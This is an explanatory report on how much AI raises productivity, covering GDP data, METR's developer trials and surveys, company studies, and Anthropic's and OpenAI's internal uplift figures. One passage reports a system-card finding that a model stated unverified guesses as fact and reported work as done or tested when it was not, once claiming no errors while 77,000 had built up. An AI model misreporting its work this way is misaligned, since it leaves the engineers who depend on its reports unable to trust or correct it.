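Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs and workplaces around AI. This helps explain why productivity gains might take years to appear, though interviews with Anthropic's own customers can't establish how large those gains are.

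### National productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. In the US it rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the whole year. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

The timing doesn't support crediting AI with the extra 0.7 points of productivity growth, because the faster period began three years before ChatGPT. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* gives growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so productivity growth fell while spending on AI rose several-fold. Other factors have evidently affected productivity more than AI has so far.

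Quarterly figures are also too unstable to show a small effect. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first estimated productivity growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 2.8%. The agency later cut this to 1.8%, as Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* reported. It raised its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%. If AI had raised productivity by 2% in total over three years, it would have added about 0.7 points a year, less than the first of those revisions.

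### What GDP leaves out

Output statistics also miss part of the AI industry. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) traces the largest gap to how Nvidia sells chips. Nvidia designs them in the US, pays foreign factories to make them, and sells them abroad to server makers. American data centers then import the servers.

In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia pays $10,000 to have a chip made and sells it for $40,000, and a data center then buys the server containing it for $50,000. US GDP is domestic spending plus exports minus imports. The accounts add $50,000 of spending and subtract $50,000 of imports, so the chip adds nothing to measured GDP. They should also include a $30,000 export for Nvidia's design work, but customs records don't capture it because Nvidia sells the chip while it is still abroad.

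Epoch AI estimates that official data understated US GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points over the past year because they omit certain Nvidia sales. If Nvidia keeps growing at its current pace, the gap could reach almost two points by the end of 2028. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) confirmed that its data do not capture these sales. Gross domestic income, which adds up wages, profits and taxes instead of spending, does include Nvidia's earnings, but it has other errors that may be larger.

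Correcting the error would raise GDP because Americans are building more AI, not because AI is making its users more productive. The same distinction matters for measured growth. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) reports that GDP grew at a 4.3% annual rate in the third quarter, helped by AI-related investment. That money pays for data centers, which will affect other industries later, if at all.

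Falling prices and free products are even harder to capture in GDP. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* estimates that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by 2,600% a year, or 27x. Growth can be this fast because if spending doubles while the price falls 13-fold, people get 26 times as much AI. But they use the extra AI for less and less valuable things, so they are not 27 times better off. On the other hand, GDP understates AI's benefits by leaving out what people gain from free chatbots.

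### Modest effects or delayed ones

Economists who expect modest effects usually start from a simple approximation:

*productivity gain ≈ share of the economy's work that AI does × average cost saving on that work*

Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that within ten years AI would profitably do about 4.6% of the work and save about 14% of the cost of that work. Multiplying these gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, too small to notice in the annual figures. On this view, however capable AI becomes at some tasks, the total gain is limited by those tasks' share of the economy.

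The estimate's weakness is that its inputs came from early chatbots. If AI did 40% of the work and saved 30% of the cost, the gain would be 12%, or about 1.1 points a year. But it is harder than it looks for AI to do a larger share of the work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic first estimated a gain of 1.8 points a year for the US. Allowing for tasks at which Claude failed cut this to 1.0–1.2, and allowing for essential tasks that AI can't speed up cut it to 0.6–0.8. The failure rates came from conversations in November 2025, just before Opus 4.5, so newer models would do better, but the essential tasks are a more lasting limit.

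Those who expect a delayed rise point to electricity. The historian Paul David described how factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson add that reorganizing can make measured productivity fall at first. If a firm of 100 people moves five of them from their usual work to redesigning how it uses AI, its sales may drop by 5% while it builds something valuable that the statistics don't count as output.

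People who expect AI to become very capable also make this argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told NPR in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that the technology will get "really, really good" but spread more slowly than people think. However, a delay can be used to explain away any disappointing figure, so people who make this argument should say when they expect productivity to rise. Electrification is also a poor guide to how long the wait will be, because firms can start using a new AI model within weeks and AI may help them reorganize.

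Anthropic's economists have modelled scenarios for AI's economic effects by 2030 without predicting which is most likely. Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?* reports that US GDP would be 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32.4% higher in the extreme one. Spread evenly over four years, these gains would add about 0.4, 2 and 7 percentage points to annual growth. Normal revisions to GDP figures could hide the modest gain indefinitely, but the substantial one would be hard to miss after a few years. Most of the growth in the extreme scenario would probably come late, because it requires AI that improves itself.

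### Why a small effect fits both short and long timelines

Forecasters with long timelines would expect slow productivity growth, and those with short timelines should expect nearly the same, because an AC or SAR could exist inside a company long before most firms had changed how they work.

The people who build AI are too few to affect national statistics directly. Suppose 20,000 people do research and engineering at the leading companies and AI makes each of them ten times as productive. That is like adding 180,000 workers, or about 0.1% of the US workforce. Cotra roughly estimates that a gain of that size could keep AI progress at twice its former pace, yet it would be too small to see in the productivity figures.

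Suppose a small effect on aggregate productivity in 2026 had a 95% chance if timelines are long and an 85% chance if they are short. By the likelihood rule, observing it would lower a 50% probability of short timelines only to 47%. A forecaster who puts much weight on this year's productivity figures, in either direction, must think the two chances are much further apart.

Transformative AI by definition has to change the economy, so over time productivity statistics should help show whether it has arrived. If productivity were still growing about 2% a year in 2030, after several more years of rapid growth in AI revenue, that would be strong evidence that transformative AI had not arrived, though a company could still be close to an AC.

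## Measuring how much AI speeds up individual workers

To learn how much AI helps the people who build it, a forecaster has to look at individual workers. An engineer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took, but can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Researchers can run an experiment that randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI. Otherwise, they have to rely on estimates from the workers or from someone who reads a record of the work.

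### METR's early-2025 trial

METR ran the best-known experiment between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports that METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code.

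Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up anything that would take more than two hours. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip determined whether the developer could use AI on that task. If so, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens, sent the finished code to a colleague for review, and reported the hours they spent, including time on changes the reviewer asked for.

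Developers in METR's trial described each task before a coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it, so AI could change how long a task took but not what counted as a task. Studies that count code lack this protection. The developers wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when they could use AI, so a researcher who counted lines would have seen a large gain.

Chance can still give one group harder tasks. The 136 tasks with AI allowed had slightly longer forecasts than the 110 without, and on a simple comparison of averages they took 34% longer. METR corrected for difficulty with a regression, which in simplified form is

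*log(time taken) = a + b × (1 if AI is allowed, 0 if not) + c × log(forecast time without AI)*

The effect of allowing AI on time is e^b − 1. METR estimated that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. To express a change in time as an uplift, a forecaster can use

*uplift = 1 ÷ (1 + change in time)*

so 19% more time is an uplift of 0.84x.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing the tasks they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine learning experts to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively. The developers were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

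Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its answers. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. METR examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and how well the developers knew them. The slowdown was larger on the tasks developers knew best.

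Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those with prior experience slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. The study's setting is a bigger limitation than inexperience. METR warned that AI might greatly speed up work on new projects or unfamiliar code, and the models tested are now far out of date. For a forecast made in late 2026, the slowdown matters less than the gap between how fast developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked.

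### The repeat, and why METR distrusts it

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR paid them $50 an hour to work on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
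| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the trial alone does not establish that AI sped anyone up. METR thinks AI probably did, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial had serious selection effects (biases from differences between the people or tasks in a study and those left out).

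More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30–50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours by hand. The lower pay probably made both problems worse.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks (the numbers here are made up). Nine take 2 hours each by hand and 1.8 hours with AI. The tenth takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI, so the developer withholds it.

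| | Hours by hand | Hours with AI | Time saved | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 38 | 18.2 | 52% | 2.1x |
| The nine submitted | 18 | 16.2 | 10% | 1.1x |

Withholding one task in ten hides nearly all of the gain. METR's regression would be less sensitive to a single long task than a comparison of total hours, because it uses logarithms and so averages the proportional saving on each task. It would find a saving of about 28% on all ten tasks, compared with 10% on the nine. Even a complete sample would therefore give an uplift of only 1.4x, well below the developer's 2.1x over all ten tasks.

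The tasks that developers did submit give a rough idea of the bias. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour. The estimate rose to about 20% when TFD assumed that half the data was missing and that the missing half resembled the most favourable cases in the sample. Those assumptions deliberately favour a large speed-up, but they don't account for tasks unlike any in the sample, such as a 20-hour job that AI cuts to two.

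Developers also ran agents in parallel, which made their time hard to measure. If a developer spends an hour on one task while an agent works on another, and reports an hour for each, the trial records two hours when only one has passed. Some developers left tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is.

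METR has considered several new designs, including paying more for a shorter trial, setting the same tasks for everyone, and assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last design would stop developers from choosing tasks according to whether AI would help, but even fewer heavy AI users would agree to take part. As of mid-November 2026, METR had mentioned no results from a redesigned trial in its *Notes*.

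### Speed uplift and value uplift

The developer might also never have done the 20-hour task by hand, in which case it is misleading to say that AI saved 18 hours. Speed uplift is how much longer the same tasks would take without AI, while value uplift is how much more valuable a person's total work is because of AI.

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) illustrates the difference with an engineer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the engineer writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes) a day, and each takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, so the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests a day.

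The old day's work would take six hours with AI instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33x. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5x. The value uplift is between these two. The lower figure leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI speeds up, and the higher one treats each extra pull request as if it were worth an hour of work. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), it rises from 4 to about 5.7, or 1.41x.

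The measures differ more as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request took five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift would be 1.67x on the old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on the new tasks. This ordering assumes that people know where AI helps them. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged this, and people who do so may move towards work that AI does badly.

METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that people take on only because AI has made it quick. For example, an academic might spend 4 hours of a 40-hour week building a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 3.9x, even though AI had no effect on the other 36 hours. If the website hardly matters to the research, the value uplift is close to 1x.

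Value uplift is the better input to a timeline forecast, because AI progress depends on how much useful research people do, not on how long their output would have taken without AI. It is also harder to measure, because the value of a document can't be timed the way a task can.

### What workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders, about AI's effect on the speed and value of their work. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) reports a median speed uplift of 3x. Three questions about value gave medians between 1.4x and 2x. One asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would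 need as replacements.

METR checked the answers by comparing questions that overlapped. Someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work with it should also say their work without AI is worth about half as much, but METR found a meaningful gap between answers to these two questions. The value answers were moderately correlated overall. METR removed only ten people for contradictory or impossible answers, such as working time that added up to far more than 100%.

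METR's review of the seven people who gave at least two value answers of 10x or more also suggested exaggeration. METR found public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. It was suspicious of two more because their descriptions did not match what agents can do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. It had too little information to judge the other two.

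METR's own staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have made them too pessimistic. METR weakly favours the first explanation. The sample is also unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who answer a long survey about AI are likely to have strong views on it.

The results of the earlier trial can be used to roughly correct these answers. Developers in that trial believed that AI had cut their time by 20%, an uplift of 1.25x, but the measured uplift was 0.84x, so they overestimated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey respondents overestimated by the same factor, their speed uplift was about 2x and their value uplift between 0.9x and 1.3x. The factor may well have changed as tools improved and people gained experience with them. METR knows of no other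 study that has compared beliefs with experimental results for the same people.

### An upper bound from transcripts

Coding agents keep a transcript of each session, so researchers can estimate how much AI speeds up work without asking anyone to give it up. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, read a shortened version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. The study measured time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message. It counted each period once even if several agents were running, which avoids the timing problem in METR's trial.

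The calculated time savings ranged from 1.5x to 13x, depending on the person. The staff member with the largest savings ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others ran between 1.05 and 1.5. Running more agents may increase output, but people may also give the extra agents less valuable work.

METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on each person's uplift because they cover only work that people chose to give to Claude Code. If a researcher spends four hours coding with a 4x time saving and four hours in meetings, the whole day would have taken 20 hours without AI, so the overall uplift is 2.5x.

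Some of the coding may also be work the researcher would not have done by hand. One METR staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that work making up 47% of the estimated hours would not have happened without AI. If the same share applied to the researcher and that work had no value, the uplift would fall to about 1.6x. The extra work must have some value, so the uplift for this made-up day lies between 1.6x and 2.5x.

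The judge's time estimates also tended to be too long. They were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates but in most cases longer, though METR had only 34 human estimates to compare. METR thinks the method can distinguish savings of 1x, 10x and 100x, but not 2x from 3x. Epoch AI has used a similar judge on the code that OpenAI's engineers contribute to Codex, and also regards the results as only an upper bound.

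### Evidence from companies

Companies can study far more people than METR can, and their early trials found clear gains. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues asked programmers to write a simple web server as quickly as possible. Those who had GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a person types, finished 56% faster. Customer support agents became 14–15% more productive with AI, with novices improving by 34%, according to a summary in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026).

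The largest of the early experiments on programmers covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Each company either gave Copilot to a random group or randomized when developers got access. Cui and colleagues combined the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* and found a 26% rise in completed tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The experiments took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot used a version of GPT-3.5 (InfoQ, 2024). They are good evidence about early autocomplete tools but weak evidence about agents that can write whole features.

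Newer studies are harder to compare because they measure many different things. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 measures of developer productivity across the research on AI coding assistants, though a typical study uses only about five. They concluded that AI can help, but that the evidence does not support a simple answer for every setting.

In early 2026, Microsoft gave its engineers two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimated that engineers who started using them in January merged 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain lasted through the four months of the study. Because engineers chose whether to use the agents, the study used the output of colleagues who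 never used either tool to predict how many pull requests adopters would have merged without the agents.

As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so adopters had not already been pulling ahead. But adopters may still have had more coding to do in early 2026. Engineers also merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on at least five days than in weeks when they used none, but people have more reason to use an agent in busy coding weeks.

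Microsoft's engineers already had other AI tools, so the 24% measures only the gain from adding command-line agents. The three researchers acknowledge that Microsoft employs them and sells Copilot.

More pull requests do not necessarily lead to more finished software. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) describes a study of over 700 software companies by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard, with data up to March 2026. After companies adopted AI agents, their lines of code rose by 30% and their pull requests by 23%, almost the same as at Microsoft. But the rate at which they completed whole features did not change by a statistically significant amount.

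Code review seems to have been the obstacle. Pull requests took 49% longer to go from submission to merging, and reviewers sent back nearly twice as large a share for changes. Chen and Stratton found no change in the size or complexity of features, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, so bigger features didn't make up for the lack of growth in their number.

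*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits by 40%, interactive agents by 140% and autonomous agents by 180%. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports that interactive agents in the study raised lines of code by 741% and pull requests by 65%, but software releases by only 20%.

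The researchers explain the gap by estimating how easily AI can replace human effort. Their elasticity of substitution is 0.25, where 0 would mean that AI and people are useful only in fixed proportions. To see what 0.25 implies, suppose that finished software depends equally on writing code, which AI does, and reviewing it, which people do:

*output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)*

The exponent −3 comes from 1 − 1 ÷ 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%. Ten times as much code raises output by 26%, and more code beyond that adds almost nothing. The equal weights are an assumption, but extra code eventually stops helping under any weights unless review speeds up too.

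Code review could speed up. By March 2026, 80% of the companies in the Harvard study used AI for some reviews, though AI wrote only 23% of review comments. If AI writes more reliable code or takes over more of the checking, finished output could start to catch up with the amount of code. Chen and Stratton also think this could happen, but their data did not yet show it.

Randomized trials of current agents are rarer. According to Murphy-Hill and colleagues, some earlier field experiments found more merged pull requests and others found no significant change. The largest recent trial took place at an Indian IT services firm in August 2026. *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 6,806 employees to work with no AI, with Anthropic's small Claude Haiku model, or with a choice of Haiku and the stronger Sonnet and Opus models.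 Participants had two 3.5-hour sessions to complete 14 programming tasks, which automatic tests scored.

This design avoids several of METR's problems. Everyone gets the same tasks, so nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI, and the employer switched off participants' usual AI tools. However, the researchers removed any task that the strongest model could solve on its first attempt, and AI would save the most time on those tasks. One day is also too short to show how people reorganize their work around agents. The trial's public registration, dated August 10, contains no results.

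### Comparing the methods

| Evidence | Estimate | What it covers | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's repeat trial, from August 2025 | 1.04x to 1.22x | Speed on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand | Too low |
| METR's survey, early 2026 | 3x speed, 1.4x to 2x value | Workers' beliefs about their whole job | Probably too high |
| METR's transcripts, January 2026 | 1.5x to 13x | Speed on work done with Claude Code | Too high |
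| Microsoft's records, early 2026 | 1.24x | Pull requests merged after adding command-line agents | Too high for finished software, but leaves out gains from older tools |

Only an experiment can check workers' estimates of their speed-up against how long the work would have taken without AI. METR's early-2025 trial did this well because developers were still willing to work without AI. As AI improves, fewer people will agree to that, so trials with voluntary participants will become less reliable just as the speed-ups become large enough to matter for timelines.

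Surveys don't have this problem, can ask about value and about work other than coding, and are cheap to run inside AI companies. Transcripts are a useful check on surveys, because someone who claims a 10x uplift should have transcripts that show a saving of at least about 10x, unless AI helps them even more outside coding. A low transcript figure is therefore more informative than a high one.

The estimates suggest a value uplift of perhaps 1.2x to 2x for skilled developers in early 2026. The lower end is close to the result for METR's returning developers, whose trial probably understated their gains, and the upper end is what workers claimed. The 3x speed figure is too high to use as a value estimate because it includes a lot of work that people did only because it had become quick to do. Models have improved considerably since early 2026, so the uplift in late 2026 is probably higher.

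The growth of uplift may be easier to estimate than its size, because a constant bias cancels out. If people always claim 1.5 times their true uplift, the ratio between two years' answers is still correct. Survey respondents put their value uplift at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, which is growth by a factor of about 1.5 in a year, and expected it to grow by a further factor of 1.25 by March 2027. METR's trials show similar growth, from 0.84x for the original group to 1.22x for those who returned, though the confidence intervals are wide and six of the 16 did not return.

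Respondents also gave the survey's figure for 2025 from memory, a year later. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with what they later report.

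## Estimating the speed-up inside AI companies

The productivity gains that matter most for timelines are those of researchers and engineers at the leading AI companies, because their work determines how good the next models are. They probably gain more from AI than most of the developers in METR's trials did, because they use new models before the public can and their employers pay for far more computing power than an ordinary firm would.

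Outsiders know little about how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies because the companies' code and work records are private. Even invited reviewers face limits. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, though it removed nothing.

Anthropic has published the most on this speed-up, and it has reasons both to overstate and to understate it. It sells coding tools, so reporting a large productivity gain is good advertising. But under its safety policy, an AI that doubles the pace of AI progress crosses a danger threshold, so reporting a large gain could also bring stricter obligations.

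### What Anthropic's staff report

In August 2025 Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers how Claude affected their productivity. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* offered bands such as "I get 20-40% more done in the same time", up to more than 100%. Anthropic (2025) reported an average gain of 50% (1.5x). From memory, staff put their gain a year earlier at 20%. The average depends on the value assigned to the top band, which 14% of respondents chose. Counting it as 300% instead of 100% would raise the average by 28 percentage points.

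About half of the respondents answered messages in company chat channels. The rest came from a group the researchers contacted directly, 31% of whom replied, so keen users of Claude were probably overrepresented. The survey was not anonymous, and Anthropic acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product.

Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Claude was involved in 59% of their work, so this extra work made up about 16% of the total. If the extra work had no value, the uplift would fall from 1.5x to about 1.26x.

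In February 2026 Anthropic surveyed 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, their estimates of the productivity gain ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%, or about 2.5x. Because the sample is so small, removing a single answer of 700% would cut the mean gain to about 115%.

Anthropic also asked the 16 whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* argues that the way Anthropic asked and followed up could make the model look less capable than it was. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 1% would give the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Anthropic then followed up only with the five people whose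 answers implied a more capable model.

The best-known figure comes from March 2026, when Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the median respondent produced about 4x as much as they would have without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, apparently describing the same poll, gives a geometric mean of about 4x. A geometric mean gives less weight to very large answers than an ordinary average does, so answers of 2x and 8x give 4x instead of 5x.

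| Date | Most capable model in use | People | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 132 | 1.5x (average) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 2.5x (average) |
| March 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 130 | about 4x (median) |

Anthropic's surveys are weak support for Kokotajlo's assumption, although their results match it. Reported uplift rose from 1.5x to 4x in seven months, doubling about every five months. But Anthropic changed the question and the answer options, reported a different kind of average, and in March asked only research teams. To measure growth, it would have to ask the same people the same question each time.

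Anthropic thinks the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4x, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. The developers in METR's first trial overestimated their uplift by a factor of about 1.5, and correcting for the same error here would reduce 4x to about 2.7x.

The timing of the poll may also have raised the answers. Staff had been using Mythos Preview for five weeks at most. In the first weeks, several people said the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When Anthropic followed up, it found each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

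A 4x uplift would not mean that the model could do these people's jobs. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on its tools.

### Code, agents and experiments

Anthropic also measures how much code its engineers merge into the company's main codebase. The daily amount per engineer was steady from 2021 to 2024 and had risen to eight times that level by the second quarter of 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code in May 2026, up from a few percent before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

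The two figures together suggest that Claude's share was well above 80%. If Claude had written only 80% of the code and people the rest, people would have been writing 1.6 times as much by hand as before they had AI (a fifth of 8x). Anthropic explains that its method misses some of Claude's code and that the code not credited to Claude includes files that other software generates.

Anthropic says the 8x figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have happened, so the fixes probably added much more to the code count than to the value of the engineer's work.

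Staff must also check what Claude tells them. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes a sample of 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished model. In 41 of them the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as done or tested when it was not. In one case it told an engineer that a new release showed no errors, when 77,000 errors had built up under names it had not searched for.

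In the same system card, Anthropic wrote that AI was meaningfully speeding up its work, mostly in engineering and less in research judgment. It said this was "well short" of doubling the pace of its AI progress. Anthropic has left most of the internal measures behind that statement unpublished for competitive reasons.

OpenAI's disclosures mainly concern how much its staff use AI. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in its research organization did 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

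Such figures can rise far faster than productivity. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use of its coding tool in the research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Willison (2026) describes a chart in which the median researcher's daily use rises from about $150 in June to about $600 in late August, and guesses that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers are very unlikely to have become four times as productive in those two months.

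OpenAI also counts experiments, which are closer to research output than tokens are. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown, which would have allowed more experiments even without better agents. People also still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

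Google has published less evidence on how much AI speeds up its researchers. Teams using a new Gemini model produced 35% more code, but that gain was probably over older AI tools, not over working without AI.

### Four meanings of "4x more productive"

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x measured and distinguished four things that people call uplift.

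Serial labor acceleration compares AI with faster staff. At 4x, a company would be equally productive without AI if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Parallel labor acceleration compares AI with more staff. At 4x, the company would be equally productive without AI if it had four times as many people with the same skills and knowledge of the company.

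Increasing staff raises output much less than increasing everyone's speed by the same factor, because extra people have to coordinate and some tasks can't start until others finish. Suppose each doubling of staff raised output by only 50%. A company with four times as many people would then produce 2.25x as much, so a parallel acceleration of 4x would equal a serial acceleration of 2.25x. Even if each of OpenAI's agent-workdays were worth a full human workday, the effect would be closer to having 4.1 times as many researchers than to having researchers who work 4.1 times as fast.

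Current-work acceleration is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which is the same idea as speed uplift.

The share of work that AI does is the hardest measure to convert into any of the others. If engineers used to spend a quarter of their week writing code and AI now does 90% of that writing, the week's work takes about 78% as long as before, a speed-up of only about 1.3x.

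Greenblatt's best guess for Anthropic's serial labor acceleration with Mythos Preview was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone, both with low confidence. Greenblatt thought a true 4x was very unlikely, partly because Anthropic employees who had considered the question in detail seemed to think it was closer to 1.5x. A 4x figure could mean only that the median employee's current tasks would take four times as long without AI.

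Greenblatt estimated that a true 4x speed-up would make AI progress about 1.75x as fast, close to Anthropic's own danger threshold. It would also have cut Greenblatt's median time until an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3, mostly because it would have meant that AI was already more capable than Greenblatt had believed.

Anthropic later answered part of this criticism by explaining that it had asked respondents about projects they would have worked on anyway. If they followed that instruction, their answers should exclude tasks they took on only because AI made them easy. They may still have thought mainly of coding and forgotten meetings, planning and waiting for experiments. Greenblatt's 1.55x is a personal judgment with no published calculation behind it.

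METR's survey of outside technical workers suggests a middle estimate. The workers reported a value uplift only about half to two-thirds as large as their speed uplift. If Anthropic's 4x was really a speed uplift and the same ratio held there, the value uplift would be about 1.9x to 2.7x.

Better surveys could narrow the gap. METR recommended that Anthropic ask more people, word the questions neutrally and let staff answer with any percentage. Greenblatt would prefer to ask people who know exactly what each kind of uplift means, even if they aren't a representative sample. Ideally, he would have an outside group do this at every AI company. For the March poll, Greenblatt's advice seems more useful, because Anthropic already had 130 answers, and more answers would not correct a misunderstanding that respondents share.

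### Working back from eight times as much code

In July 2026 Kwa tried to estimate uplift without relying on people's opinions of their own productivity. Kwa started from Anthropic's 8x code figure and estimated how much more research those engineers must be producing, given that coding is only part of their job. Kwa published the estimate as a personal view, and some colleagues at METR disagree with it.

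The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y = C^b × O^(1 − b)*

Here *Y* is the value of a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *O* is the amount of other work, and *b* is the share of time that the researcher spent coding before AI. Setting both amounts to 1 before AI makes *Y* equal to 1. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help at all with anything else. Code rises to 8, other work stays at 1, and

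*Y = 8^0.5 × 1^0.5 = 2.83*

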